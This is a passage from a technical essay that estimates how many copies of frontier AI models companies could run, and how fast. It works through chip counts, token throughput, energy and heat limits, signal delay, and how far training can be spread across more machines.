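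To get as many copies as possible, Dean puts one set of weights on each chip. Another 1.8 terabytes is set aside for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for caches. Dean assumes 250 layers and an average text of 20,000 tokens, and estimates that 440 caches fit, or 25 gigabytes per cache. Each pass reads 16 terabytes in 22 milliseconds, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. A thousand chips run 440,000 copies.

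To get fast copies, Dean spreads each set of weights over ten chips and uses it to serve only ten copies. The ten chips read the 5.3 terabytes in 0.74 milliseconds, so each copy generates 1,350 tokens a second. The thousand chips now run just 1,000 copies, and their total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

The fast case assumes that the chips lose no time exchanging results. A rough correction is easy to make. Suppose each layer needs four synchronisations, as in Erdil's model, and each takes one microsecond. Then

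250 × 4 × 1 microsecond = 1 millisecond,

and a pass takes 1.74 milliseconds instead of 0.74, so the speed falls to about 575 tokens a second. Other delays give different answers.

| Time per synchronisation | Added to each pass | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dean's assumption) | 0 | 1,350 |
| 0.2 microseconds | 0.2 ms | 1,060 |
| 1 microsecond | 1 ms | 575 |
| 3.2 microseconds | 3.2 ms | 254 |

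The last row uses the delay that SiFAR achieved with only eight GPUs. But if the chips could fetch weights the whole time they wait, a delay of one microsecond would allow 1,000 tokens a second.

Dean was relatively confident that delays between chips would not change the forecast much. That holds for the slow case, where an extra millisecond per token lowers the speed only from 45 to 43 tokens a second. It also roughly holds for the mixture Dean expects for early 2027, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips. Those figures are consistent with each set of four chips serving 300 copies, and an extra millisecond per token would then lower the speed to about 190 tokens a second. Delay matters most when running a few copies as fast as possible.

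Dean's calculation also leaves out the time arithmetic takes, which matters in the slow case. Generating 440 tokens with ten trillion weights takes 8.8×10^15 operations. At 16-bit precision, a chip equal to 100 H100s would need 88 milliseconds for that, four times as long as the reading takes. If the chip did 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast, it would just keep up with the reading, but only with every arithmetic unit constantly busy. At a more realistic half of peak speed, the 440,000 copies would each run at about 23 tokens a second.

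The forecast also gives several counts of copies. Its summary gives about a million copies running at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, while its tables list fewer, slower copies. Each count is for copies running on 6% of the company's computing power. The table below converts each count to tokens per second, using AI 2027's figure of ten words a second for human thought.

| Part of the forecast | Copies | Tokens/s per copy | × human thought | Total tokens/s |
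|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, first quarter of 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 17 | 69 million |
| Tables, last quarter of 2027 | 600,000 | 430 | 32 | 258 million |
| Summary, end of 2027 | 1 million | 667 | 50 | 667 million |

The summary's total is 2.6 times the tables' total for the same period. The tables are safer to cite because Dean works out the chips and model sizes they are based on.

### Chips and tokens by late 2026

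Dean measures chips in H100-equivalents, counting a newer chip as several H100s according to its arithmetic speed. The forecast expected the world to have 18 million by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of more than 15 million in January 2026, based on Epoch's database of chip sales, which is close to the forecast. By May the total was roughly 20 million, according to clawdbytes (2026), which summarises a later Epoch analysis.

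The forecast for a single company held up too. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of a million H100-equivalents in 2025 and four million in 2026. Clawdbytes gives Epoch's estimate for OpenAI as about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Dean also expected the leader to spend $30 billion on computing in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion. These company figures are much less certain than the world total. Epoch's range for Google DeepMind is about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

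OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. So a company with a very valuable model could try to rent chips beyond those it used for training. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as renting most of their capacity.

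Companies publish how many tokens they process more often than how many copies they run. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in mid-2026 that its products processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, over 300 times as many as two years before. The monthly total works out to about 1.2 billion tokens a second. Developers using Google's models through its programming interface accounted for 19 billion tokens a minute at the time and nearly 32 billion by October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

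Thirty-two billion tokens a minute is about 530 million a second. If all of them were output, that would equal more than ten million copies writing 50 tokens a second. But the total includes tokens that models read, and agents read far more than they write. If a tenth of the tokens were output, they would amount to about a million copies running around the clock, and if only a hundredth were, about 100,000. Many of these copies are also of small, cheap models. Individual users run far fewer copies. Lian and colleagues describe large agent systems as having thousands of parallel sessions.

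### A current estimate

How many copies of a frontier model could a leading company run at the end of 2026? The answer depends on the following assumptions:

- The company has four million H100-equivalents, Dean's average for 2026 and a little over twice what OpenAI had a year earlier. They take the form of 1.6 million B200s, in about 22,000 racks of 72.
- The model has two trillion weights at 8 bits. This is a guess, since the leading companies keep the sizes of their models secret.
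- Each rack holds one set of weights and keeps 1.8 terabytes spare, which leaves about ten terabytes for caches.
- Each copy is working with a text of 100,000 tokens, which is reasonable for an agent in the middle of a long task.

Dean's breakdown for 2026 allocates 28% of a leading company's computing power to serving customers and 4% to AI systems that help with its research. The cache sizes below come from two open models.

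| Cache design | Cache per copy | Copies per rack | On all chips | On 32% of chips | On 4% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Llama 405B | 26 GB | 385 | 8.5 million | 2.7 million | 340,000 |
| Like DeepSeek-V3 | 3.5 GB | 2,860 | 63 million | 20 million | 2.5 million |

A full rack reads about 12 terabytes per pass at 576 TB/s, so a copy can't exceed 48 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Real systems may reach about half that speed. The company could therefore run between 3 and 20 million copies on the chips it already uses for inference, at 25 to 50 tokens a second each. The lower end is more plausible because it is not far above the million or so copies that Google's traffic might represent, though it doesn't account for the time chips spend reading prompts.

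This supports Amodei's claim that a company could run millions of copies, but not at the speed he gives. AI 2027 puts human thought at about 13 tokens a second, so a copy running at 25 to 50 tokens a second is only two to four times as fast. It is 10 to 100 times as fast, the range Amodei gives, if compared with a fast typist. Running every copy at ten times the rate of thought would take 133 tokens a second. At that speed, allowing a millisecond per pass for synchronisation, a rack would have time to read less than two terabytes of caches, so it could serve only about a sixth as many copies, even with perfect software.

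A copy also counts as less than one worker if the model needs many attempts to do one person's job. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that the more computation a model needs for each task, the fewer copies a company can run at once. If matching one good researcher took a hundred copies working in parallel, 3 to 20 million copies would equal 30,000 to 200,000 researchers.

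## Energy, heat and signal delay

Running millions of copies takes a lot of electricity, and the chips turn nearly all of it into heat. This heat limits how tightly engineers can pack the chips, and signals take longer to travel between chips that are farther apart, which slows the system.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

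kT ln 2

of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The laws of physics never merge two different states of an isolated system into one. If a memory cell ends up holding 0 whether it started with 0 or 1, some trace of its starting value must therefore remain elsewhere. That trace goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

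The limit therefore applies to losing information, and computing doesn't always lose it. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output reveals the input, and the operation has no minimum heat. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so a 0 doesn't reveal the inputs. Even a memory cell can sometimes be cleared without losing information. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* (Li and Vitányi) points out that if two cells are known to hold the same value, a program can cancel one against the other, because it can restore the cleared cell from the one that remains.

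### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids the Landauer limit by using only steps that it can undo. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, X, Y and Z, and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. If Z starts at 0, the gate sets it to X AND Y and leaves X and Y unchanged. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps are enough for any computation.

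The drawback of reversible computing is that intermediate results pile up. The computer can copy out its answer and then run backwards to clear them, but until then it needs memory for every step. Bennett later found a method that stores a limited number of checkpoints and recomputes the stretches between them. In Li and Vitányi's analysis, n checkpoints cover 2ⁿ − 1 stretches of the original program, but the computer has to compute about 3ⁿ stretches. With ten checkpoints, it covers 1,023 stretches and does about 58 times as much work as the original program.

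Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits also switch gently. An ordinary gate discharges its stored energy all at once, as heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers its supply voltage gradually and recovers most of the energy. Frank, Brocato and colleagues (2020), in *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS*, give the loss for a steady change in voltage, ignoring current that leaks through transistors that are switched off:

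energy lost per switch = CV² × RC ÷ τ,

where C is the capacitance of the circuit (its capacity to store charge), V the voltage, R the resistance and τ the time the change takes. Doubling τ halves the loss. A company could then use twice as many circuits at half the speed, and get the same total output for half the power. That would help it run more copies of an AI system, but each copy would be slower.

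Reversible computing hardware is at an early stage. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested a reversible chip, Ice River, that used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* describes the chip's logic as deliberately simple, consisting of adders and shift registers. An outside engineer, Aatmesh Shrivastava, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream. Reversible chips run cooler, so designers can pack more of them together to make up for their slowness, but this raises the cost.

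### How far ordinary chips can improve

Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS, which constantly erases information. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the H100 at 10^15 16-bit operations a second for 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about 240 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit.

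One operation involves far more than one bit, though. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800 transistors, and the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every operation it completes per tick. A transistor also has to work reliably, which takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. On top of that, the chip has to charge its wires. The researchers gave each quantity a range that future CMOS chips might reach:

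| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Length of wire charged per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance of the wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The central estimate from many random combinations of values in these ranges, counting the energy of both transistors and wires, was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. If the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, this equals 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. A summary by Ho and colleagues gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 207-fold gain would take 21 years. The estimate excludes reversible chips, analog chips and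 chips that compute inside their memory.

Nvidia rates the newer B200 at 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second for 1,000 watts, or 0.44 picojoules per operation. That makes it 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, but still about 130 times short of the 16-bit limit. With 4-bit numbers, the B200 is four times as fast, which leaves it about 520 times short of the 4-bit limit. The gap is larger at 4 bits because Ho and colleagues assume that 4-bit arithmetic takes a sixteenth of the energy of 16-bit arithmetic, while on the B200 it takes a quarter.

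Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from a memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit weight takes about 80 picojoules, more than a hundred times the energy of an operation on the H100. Saving energy is therefore a second reason, besides speed, for many copies to share each reading of the weights.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

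A chip's power grows with its capacitance, its clock rate and the square of its voltage. For decades, this let manufacturers raise clock rates without making chips hotter. Suppose they halved the length, width and voltage of every transistor. Four times as many fitted in the same area, each with half the capacitance, and each could switch twice as fast. The heat per square centimetre changed by

4 × ½ × ¼ × 2 = 1,

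where the quarter comes from halving the voltage. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. The insulation inside transistors was only a few atoms thick, and lowering the voltage further would have made them slow or leaky. Without the voltage cut, the same shrink makes a chip four times as hot per square centimetre.

Markov writes that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. An industry forecast had predicted 10 GHz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power had become the main constraint on the speed of a single processor. The H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, a lower clock speed than a desktop Pentium 4 from 2002. Better cooling helps only a little. Even with liquid helium, enthusiasts have pushed ordinary processors to no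 more than about 9 GHz.

Manufacturers instead put several slower processors on each chip. If halving the clock rate lets the voltage fall by a quarter, a processor uses 28% of its former power. Two of these slower processors can then do the work of the original for 56% of the power, provided that the work can be split between them. Today's AI hardware uses many slower processors rather than a few fast ones partly because of this change.

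### Heat in stacked chips

Stacking chips shortens the wires between them, but the layers have to share the same outer surface for cooling. An H100 gives off 700 watts from 8.1 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. According to Anders Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, pumped coolant carries away 10,000 to 100,000 watts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference. If the chip is 50 degrees hotter than the coolant, that comes to between 50 and 500 watts per square centimetre. At the top of that range, cooling from one side could handle a stack of five H100s at full power, but at the bottom it could not handle even one.

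A taller stack has to run more slowly or have coolant flowing between its layers, and the space for coolant makes the wires longer again. Memory gives off much less heat than processors do, so it is easier to stack. Li and Vitányi use an extreme example to show that efficiency alone doesn't solve the heat problem. A cubic centimetre containing 10^18 gates, each switching a billion times a second and using only kT of energy per switch, would give off three million watts.

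### The power of one copy

Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, a token takes 200 billion operations. On an H100 at full efficiency, these would take

2 × 10^11 × 0.7 × 10⁻¹² = 0.14 joules.

If the chip does useful arithmetic only 10% of the time but draws full power throughout, the energy per token rises to 1.4 joules. A copy writing 100 tokens a second then needs 140 watts, and a million such copies need 140 megawatts. These estimates are slightly too high, because idle arithmetic units draw less power than busy ones.

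The power per copy depends heavily on how many copies share the hardware. The next table shows the power per copy for systems described earlier, assuming that a rack of 72 B200s draws 120 kilowatts and that each chip in Davies and colleagues' limit study draws 500 watts, half as much as a B200.

| System | Tokens/s per copy | Watts per copy | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active weights, H100s | 100 | 140 | 1.4 |
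| Rack of 72, 385 copies with large caches | 25–50 | 310 | 6–12 |
| Rack of 72, 2,860 copies with compact caches | 25–50 | 42 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Llama 405B on 128 chips, 12,000 copies with short texts | 28 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Llama 405B on 128 chips, one copy | 740 | 64,000 | 86 |

Running Llama 405B as a single fast copy takes about 450 times as much energy per token as filling the same chips with slow copies, if the chips draw full power in both cases. The true ratio is probably smaller, because chips serving one copy spend much of their time waiting. The study also assumed near-perfect engineering, so real systems will use more energy than its figure of 0.2 joules.

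Measurements from a working service are broadly consistent with about a joule per token. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, including idle machines and cooling. At 1.4 joules per token, that is enough to generate about 600 tokens. Google didn't publish the model's size or the length of the typical answer, so this is only a rough check.

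The 140 megawatts for a million copies covers only the chips. Other parts of the servers, networking and cooling could double that to 280 megawatts. In 2026 companies were building single sites of a gigawatt or more, enough for three or four million such copies. The 22,000-rack company imagined in the previous section would need about 2.6 gigawatts before cooling. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and its projection that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Electricity therefore doesn't rule out millions of copies, but a billion at 100 tokens a second would take 280 gigawatts, five times what all data centres used in 2025.

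Electricity is also cheap compared with chips. At the ten cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues assume, a copy drawing 140 watts costs 1.4 cents an hour. Powering an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, while the chip cost about $30,000 in 2023. A company is more likely to have trouble getting a large enough power connection than paying the bill.

### Comparison with a brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a person thinks ten words a second, as AI 2027 assumes, each word takes 2 joules. The copy in the first row of the table uses 1.4 joules per token, or 1.9 joules per word. It runs at 7.5 times human speed on 140 watts, or 19 watts for each human-speed thinker, which is close to the brain's power only by coincidence. If people think only two words a second, which is roughly what Zheng and Meister's measurements of behaviour suggest, the brain uses 10 joules per word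 and the copy is about five times as efficient.

The brain does more operations per joule than an H100 or a B200. At the rough estimate of 10^15 operations a second used earlier, it does 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 36 times as many as an H100 at 16 bits. Ho and colleagues note that some estimates put the precision of the brain's operations at around 4 bits, and at that precision the brain does only five or six times as many operations per joule as a B200. The CMOS limit is well above the brain's figure at either precision.

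Neither comparison accounts for the quality of the thinking. If a model needs a hundred attempts to match one from a person, it needs a hundred times the energy. The figure of 1.4 joules per token also leaves out the energy used to read long prompts and run the programs that an agent uses. It leaves out the energy used for training too, but many copies share that. Patel and Singh put the electricity used to train GPT-3 at 1,287 megawatt-hours, enough to generate about 3.3 trillion tokens at 1.4 joules each. By Altman's figure, OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or roughly 133 billion tokens. At that rate, it would have generated 3.3 trillion tokens in about 25 days.

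The 20-watt figure for the brain is also incomplete. The brain depends on a body, and the whole body uses about 100 watts. Raising and educating a researcher takes two decades. The brain also uses part of its energy for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive.

### How long signals take

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. In optical fibre and cables, signals travel at about two-thirds of that speed. Signals in on-chip wires are slower still, and Sandberg's post assumes a tenth of the speed of light. The table shows a signal's round-trip time, ignoring delays in switches and software, and how long that would seem to a fast mind.

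| Distance | Round trip | To a mind 1,000 times faster | To a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, 3 cm | 2 nanoseconds | 2 microseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Rack, 2 m | 20 nanoseconds | 20 microseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Building, 300 m | 3 microseconds | 3 milliseconds | 3 seconds |
| Far side of the Earth, 20,000 km | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2.3 days |

A round trip of 100 milliseconds, typical of a long international connection, is equivalent to a 100-second wait for a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person. For the fastest services of 2026, which run at about 75 times human speed, it is equivalent to 7.5 seconds.

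How much signal delay slows the work depends on how often the mind has to wait. Suppose it needs something from a distant site after every minute of its own thinking. That minute takes 60 milliseconds of real time and the reply takes another 100, so the mind does a minute's work every 160 milliseconds. It therefore works at 375 times human speed instead of 1,000. Even an infinitely fast mind could not exceed 600 times human speed on this task. If the mind can do something else while waiting, the delay slows it much less.

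*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers a mind a million times faster than a person's, for which light travels only 300 metres per subjective second, roughly the speed of a jetliner. The essay concludes that such a mind could hold real-time conversations only with others in the same building. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* discusses how much delay a society can tolerate before it splits up, and cites Magellan's expedition, which was out of touch for three years. By that standard, a subjective delay of two days between such minds on Earth is short, so distance would disrupt close teamwork among them long before it split their society apart.

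Copies working on separate tasks rarely need to exchange data, so they can run on different continents. Training one model across distant sites is harder because the sites have to share their updates to the model.

### Why a faster machine has to be smaller

If every part of a machine must be able to influence every other part within one step, a signal has to cross the whole machine in that time. Sandberg's post therefore limits the machine's radius to half the distance that light covers in one step. A machine with one-nanosecond steps can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres. A machine the size of the Earth could take only about 25 steps a second. A brain roughly fits the rule, since its signals take up to 100 milliseconds to arrive and its neurons fire at most about 100 times a second.

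Suppose engineers want to make such a machine k times faster without changing its design. They have to make it k times smaller in every direction, which leaves 1/k² of the surface. It also performs k times as many operations a second, and if each takes the same energy as before, it gives off k times as much heat. The heat per square centimetre therefore rises by

k × k² = k³.

Li and Vitányi reach the same result for flat chips with shorter wires. A machine that gives off 86 watts per square centimetre, like an H100, would give off 86,000 if it ran ten times faster, about 14 times as much as the surface of the Sun. To make a machine k times faster without increasing the heat per square centimetre, engineers would have to cut the energy per operation by a factor of k³. On this reasoning, the 207-fold gain in energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues expect would allow only a sixfold increase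 in speed.

This rule does not yet limit current AI systems, because most of their delay comes from software and switches. In the limit study, Llama 405B needs 378 synchronisations per token. If each took only 20 nanoseconds, the time a signal needs to cross a two-metre rack and return, one copy could write about 130,000 tokens a second, nearly 10,000 times AI 2027's rate of human thought. At the B200's 8-bit efficiency, the arithmetic would take about 24 kilowatts. Moving every weight across a chip for each token, at 0.6 picojoules per bit, would take about 260 kilowatts more, so the rack would need to shed more than twice the heat of a current one. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but neither the speed of light nor the energy needed to move data rules it out.

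Running at a million times human speed is much harder. Each synchronisation would have to finish in 0.2 nanoseconds, less than half a clock cycle on an H100. In that time, a signal in a cable could travel only two centimetres and back, so the whole model would have to fit in a space that size. Using fewer layers or generating more tokens per pass would allow more time for each synchronisation.

A large machine can do more computing in total if its processors run slowly, because they need less room for cooling. Sandberg's post considers a sphere with a radius of one kilometre, filled with very small processors and the pipes needed to cool them. At full speed, the post's formula leaves only about 0.5% of the volume for computing, although the post itself states 0.1%. If the processors run at 3% of full speed and use reversible logic, they give off a thousandth of the heat and can fill 86% of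 the volume, so the sphere as a whole does about five times as much computing. Such a machine would suit a very large population of slow minds better than one fast mind. It could also contain small, fast groups that communicate with one another more slowly.

### The ultimate limits

Lloyd asked how fast a one-kilogram computer could be if only the laws of physics limited it. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs at least a certain time to change from one distinguishable state to another. This gives

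maximum operations per second = 2E ÷ πħ,

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, mc², it would do 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more gates makes each gate slower and leaves the total unchanged, so parallel processing doesn't raise the limit.

Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to reach this limit. The computer's memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at over half a billion degrees. Correcting even one error in every ten billion operations would mean getting rid of 4 × 10^26 watts of heat, about as much power as the Sun gives off. For ordinary solid matter storing one bit per atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the Landauer heat alone would be 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight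 that reaches the Earth, so such a computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch each clock cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. If a GPU weighs about a kilogram, Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is some 10^21 times higher, and the limit for matter turned entirely into energy is more than 10^31 times higher. Markov calls limits of this kind too loose to constrain practical computers. The CMOS limit is only a few hundred times above current chips.

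Markov considers the limit that signal speed places on parallel computing much tighter. In t steps, a signal can reach a number of processors that grows with t² on a flat chip and t³ in a solid block. Each processor can do at most t steps of work in that time, so the total work can't grow faster than t³ on the chip or t⁴ in the block. Ignoring constant factors, a computation that takes one processor a trillion steps needs at least 10,000 steps on a flat machine and 1,000 in a solid one, however many processors it has. The theory of parallel computing described earlier assumes that results arrive instantly, so it allows some computations to finish in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with their size. In a real machine, the later steps take longer because their inputs come from farther away.

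## How far training can be spread over more machines

Running more copies of a model doesn't make any of them more capable. The copies can keep notes and pass them on, but they all use the same fixed weights until somebody trains those weights further or trains a new model. Arguments that AI systems could keep improving themselves therefore depend on how fast training can go, and training, like decoding, is a sequence of steps.

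In each training step, called an update, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the tokens that follow. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the errors. A rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Extra machines can shorten an update or let it cover more text, but updates must run one after another because each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

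### Dividing one update among many chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to split the work:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups add up their gradients with an all-reduce before changing the weights.
- Tensor parallelism divides the matrices within each layer, as it does in decoding.
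- In pipeline parallelism, the software cuts the batch into small pieces and sends them one after another through the groups of chips that hold successive layers, so that every group has something to work on.
- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

Some chips in a pipeline sit idle while it fills and empties. With S stages and a batch split into m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for (S−1)/(S−1+m) of the time. For 16 stages, that is 48% with 16 pieces and 19% with 64. Newer schedules fill almost all of these gaps with work that no other stage is waiting for.

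Each method requires more communication as the work is split into more parts, so the largest clusters combine all four. The number of chips they can use efficiently depends mainly on the model's width and the batch size, because increasing either one adds work that chips can do in parallel, while adding layers or updates mostly adds steps that must run in order.

### The critical batch size

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, because random differences between texts average out. Once the gradient is accurate enough, more text hardly improves it. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for the improvement from one update, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph restate:

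improvement = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + B_noise/B).

B is the batch size in tokens. B_noise, the noise scale, measures how much the gradients from different texts disagree. If the noise scale stays constant, the formula also gives the number of updates and the amount of text needed to reach a given level of performance:

| Batch size | Updates | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the noise scale | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |
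| Equal to the noise scale | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Ten times the noise scale | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |

Going from the first row to the second cuts the number of updates by a factor of 5.5 and needs 1.8 times as much text, while going from the second to the third cuts updates by a factor of only 1.8 and needs 5.5 times as much text. Above the critical batch size, which is the noise scale in the formula, the text needed grows by a larger factor than the number of updates falls. The critical batch size rises during training because a better model's remaining errors are harder to detect in a small sample.

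Zhang and colleagues later found that the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the amount of training text in tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this rule. Dividing D by the critical batch size gives roughly the minimum number of updates a run needs.

| Training text (tokens) | Critical batch (tokens) | Updates |
|---|---|---|
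| 10 billion | 1.1 million | 8,700 |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 15 trillion | 36 million | 420,000 |

Real runs often use smaller batches and make more updates. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of open models for comparing training data, lists a run that made 242,204 updates on a trillion tokens. According to Ceramic's *the yield rate of large training clusters*, a company blog post, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million tokens. That comes to about 940,000 updates, or one every 6.6 seconds over the 72 days of training.

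The last row of the table is a long extrapolation, since the 2025 study applied the rule only to runs of up to 152 billion tokens. The rule may also slightly underestimate the critical batch for newer optimisers. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The rule puts the critical batch for that much text at 1.2 million tokens, but even the largest batch raised the final prediction error by no more than 0.004.

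How far very large runs can be spread over more machines depends heavily on how quickly the critical batch grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training computation, while the Chinese company DeepSeek found that it grows with roughly the cube root. If the amount of text follows the Chinchilla rule, a run with a thousand times as much computation needs ten times as many updates on the first assumption, about three times as many on the second, and about six times as many under Zhang and colleagues' rule. DeepSeek trained many of its models on more text than the Chinchilla rule gives, so its result may not hold for runs that follow that rule.

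### The latency wall

Each update also has a minimum duration, however many chips share it. Epoch AI calls the resulting limit on the size of a training run the latency wall. Its calculation adds the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds per matrix multiplication to about 9.2 microseconds for an all-reduce among eight GPUs. The chips go through a layer's four multiplications once forwards and once backwards, so

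8 × 13.7 microseconds = 110 microseconds per layer.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simpler model, with two multiplications per layer in each direction, each taking 9 microseconds. Both analyses then calculate how many updates fit into the longest acceptable run, how much text those updates cover and what model size the Chinchilla rule gives for that much text. The table shows both calculations, including some intermediate figures derived from the published ones.

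| | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 3 months | 9 months |
| Batch size (tokens) | 4 million | 60 million |
| Layers | 100 | About 850 |
| Minimum time per update | 3.6 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Updates | 2.2 billion | 230 million |
| Weights | 440 trillion | 700 trillion |
| Total operations | 2 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^31 |

Epoch AI's calculation uses a rumoured batch size for GPT-4 and assumes that the chips exchanging results sit in the same machine. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimates a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 operations. Its overall range for the limit is 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 operations.

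In both models, the largest possible run is proportional to

(batch size × length of run ÷ (layers × delay))².

Doubling the batch size or halving the delay would allow a run four times as large. Epoch AI suggests cutting the delay with larger servers and direct links between all machines. Models might also work with fewer layers, since some researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers of trained models with little harm.

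Current practice is far from this limit. Four million H100s, the stock assumed earlier for a leading company in 2026, would perform about 10^28 operations in three months at 35% of their peak speed. The low end of Epoch AI's range for the limit is at least 300 times higher.

The serial minimum is also short for a model of today's size. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so its 940,000 updates would take at least 3.6 hours at 110 microseconds per layer, or 13 hours at 400. To finish in 3.6 hours, Meta would have needed about three million H100s running at full speed, and dividing the work so finely would have kept them far below full speed. The supply of chips and how efficiently they can share an update therefore limit how fast a company can retrain such a model long before the latency wall does.

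### When moving data becomes the bottleneck

Efficiency starts to fall well before the wall. When a company adds chips, each one does less arithmetic per update, but the data it must exchange doesn't shrink as fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs, searched for the best way to divide each one among chips, and recorded the size at which efficiency fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

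| Hardware | Dense models (operations) | Mixtures of experts (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s with standard links | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Fast links between all GPUs, not just within a machine | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

For dense models, either improvement alone raises the threshold 5 to 20 times, and both together raise it 2,500 times. If the critical batch size grew as fast as DeepSeek found, the threshold would reach 3 × 10^33 operations on ordinary H100s, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. The simulation ignores chip failures and assumes tokens spread evenly among experts, so real thresholds are probably lower.

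Beyond the threshold, extra chips still help as long as bandwidth is the bottleneck. Total output grows as roughly the two-thirds or three-quarters power of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips do about five times as much work. Once delay is the bottleneck, extra chips add nothing. Cost may stop a company sooner, because a run of 10^30 operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

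### Utilisation in real runs

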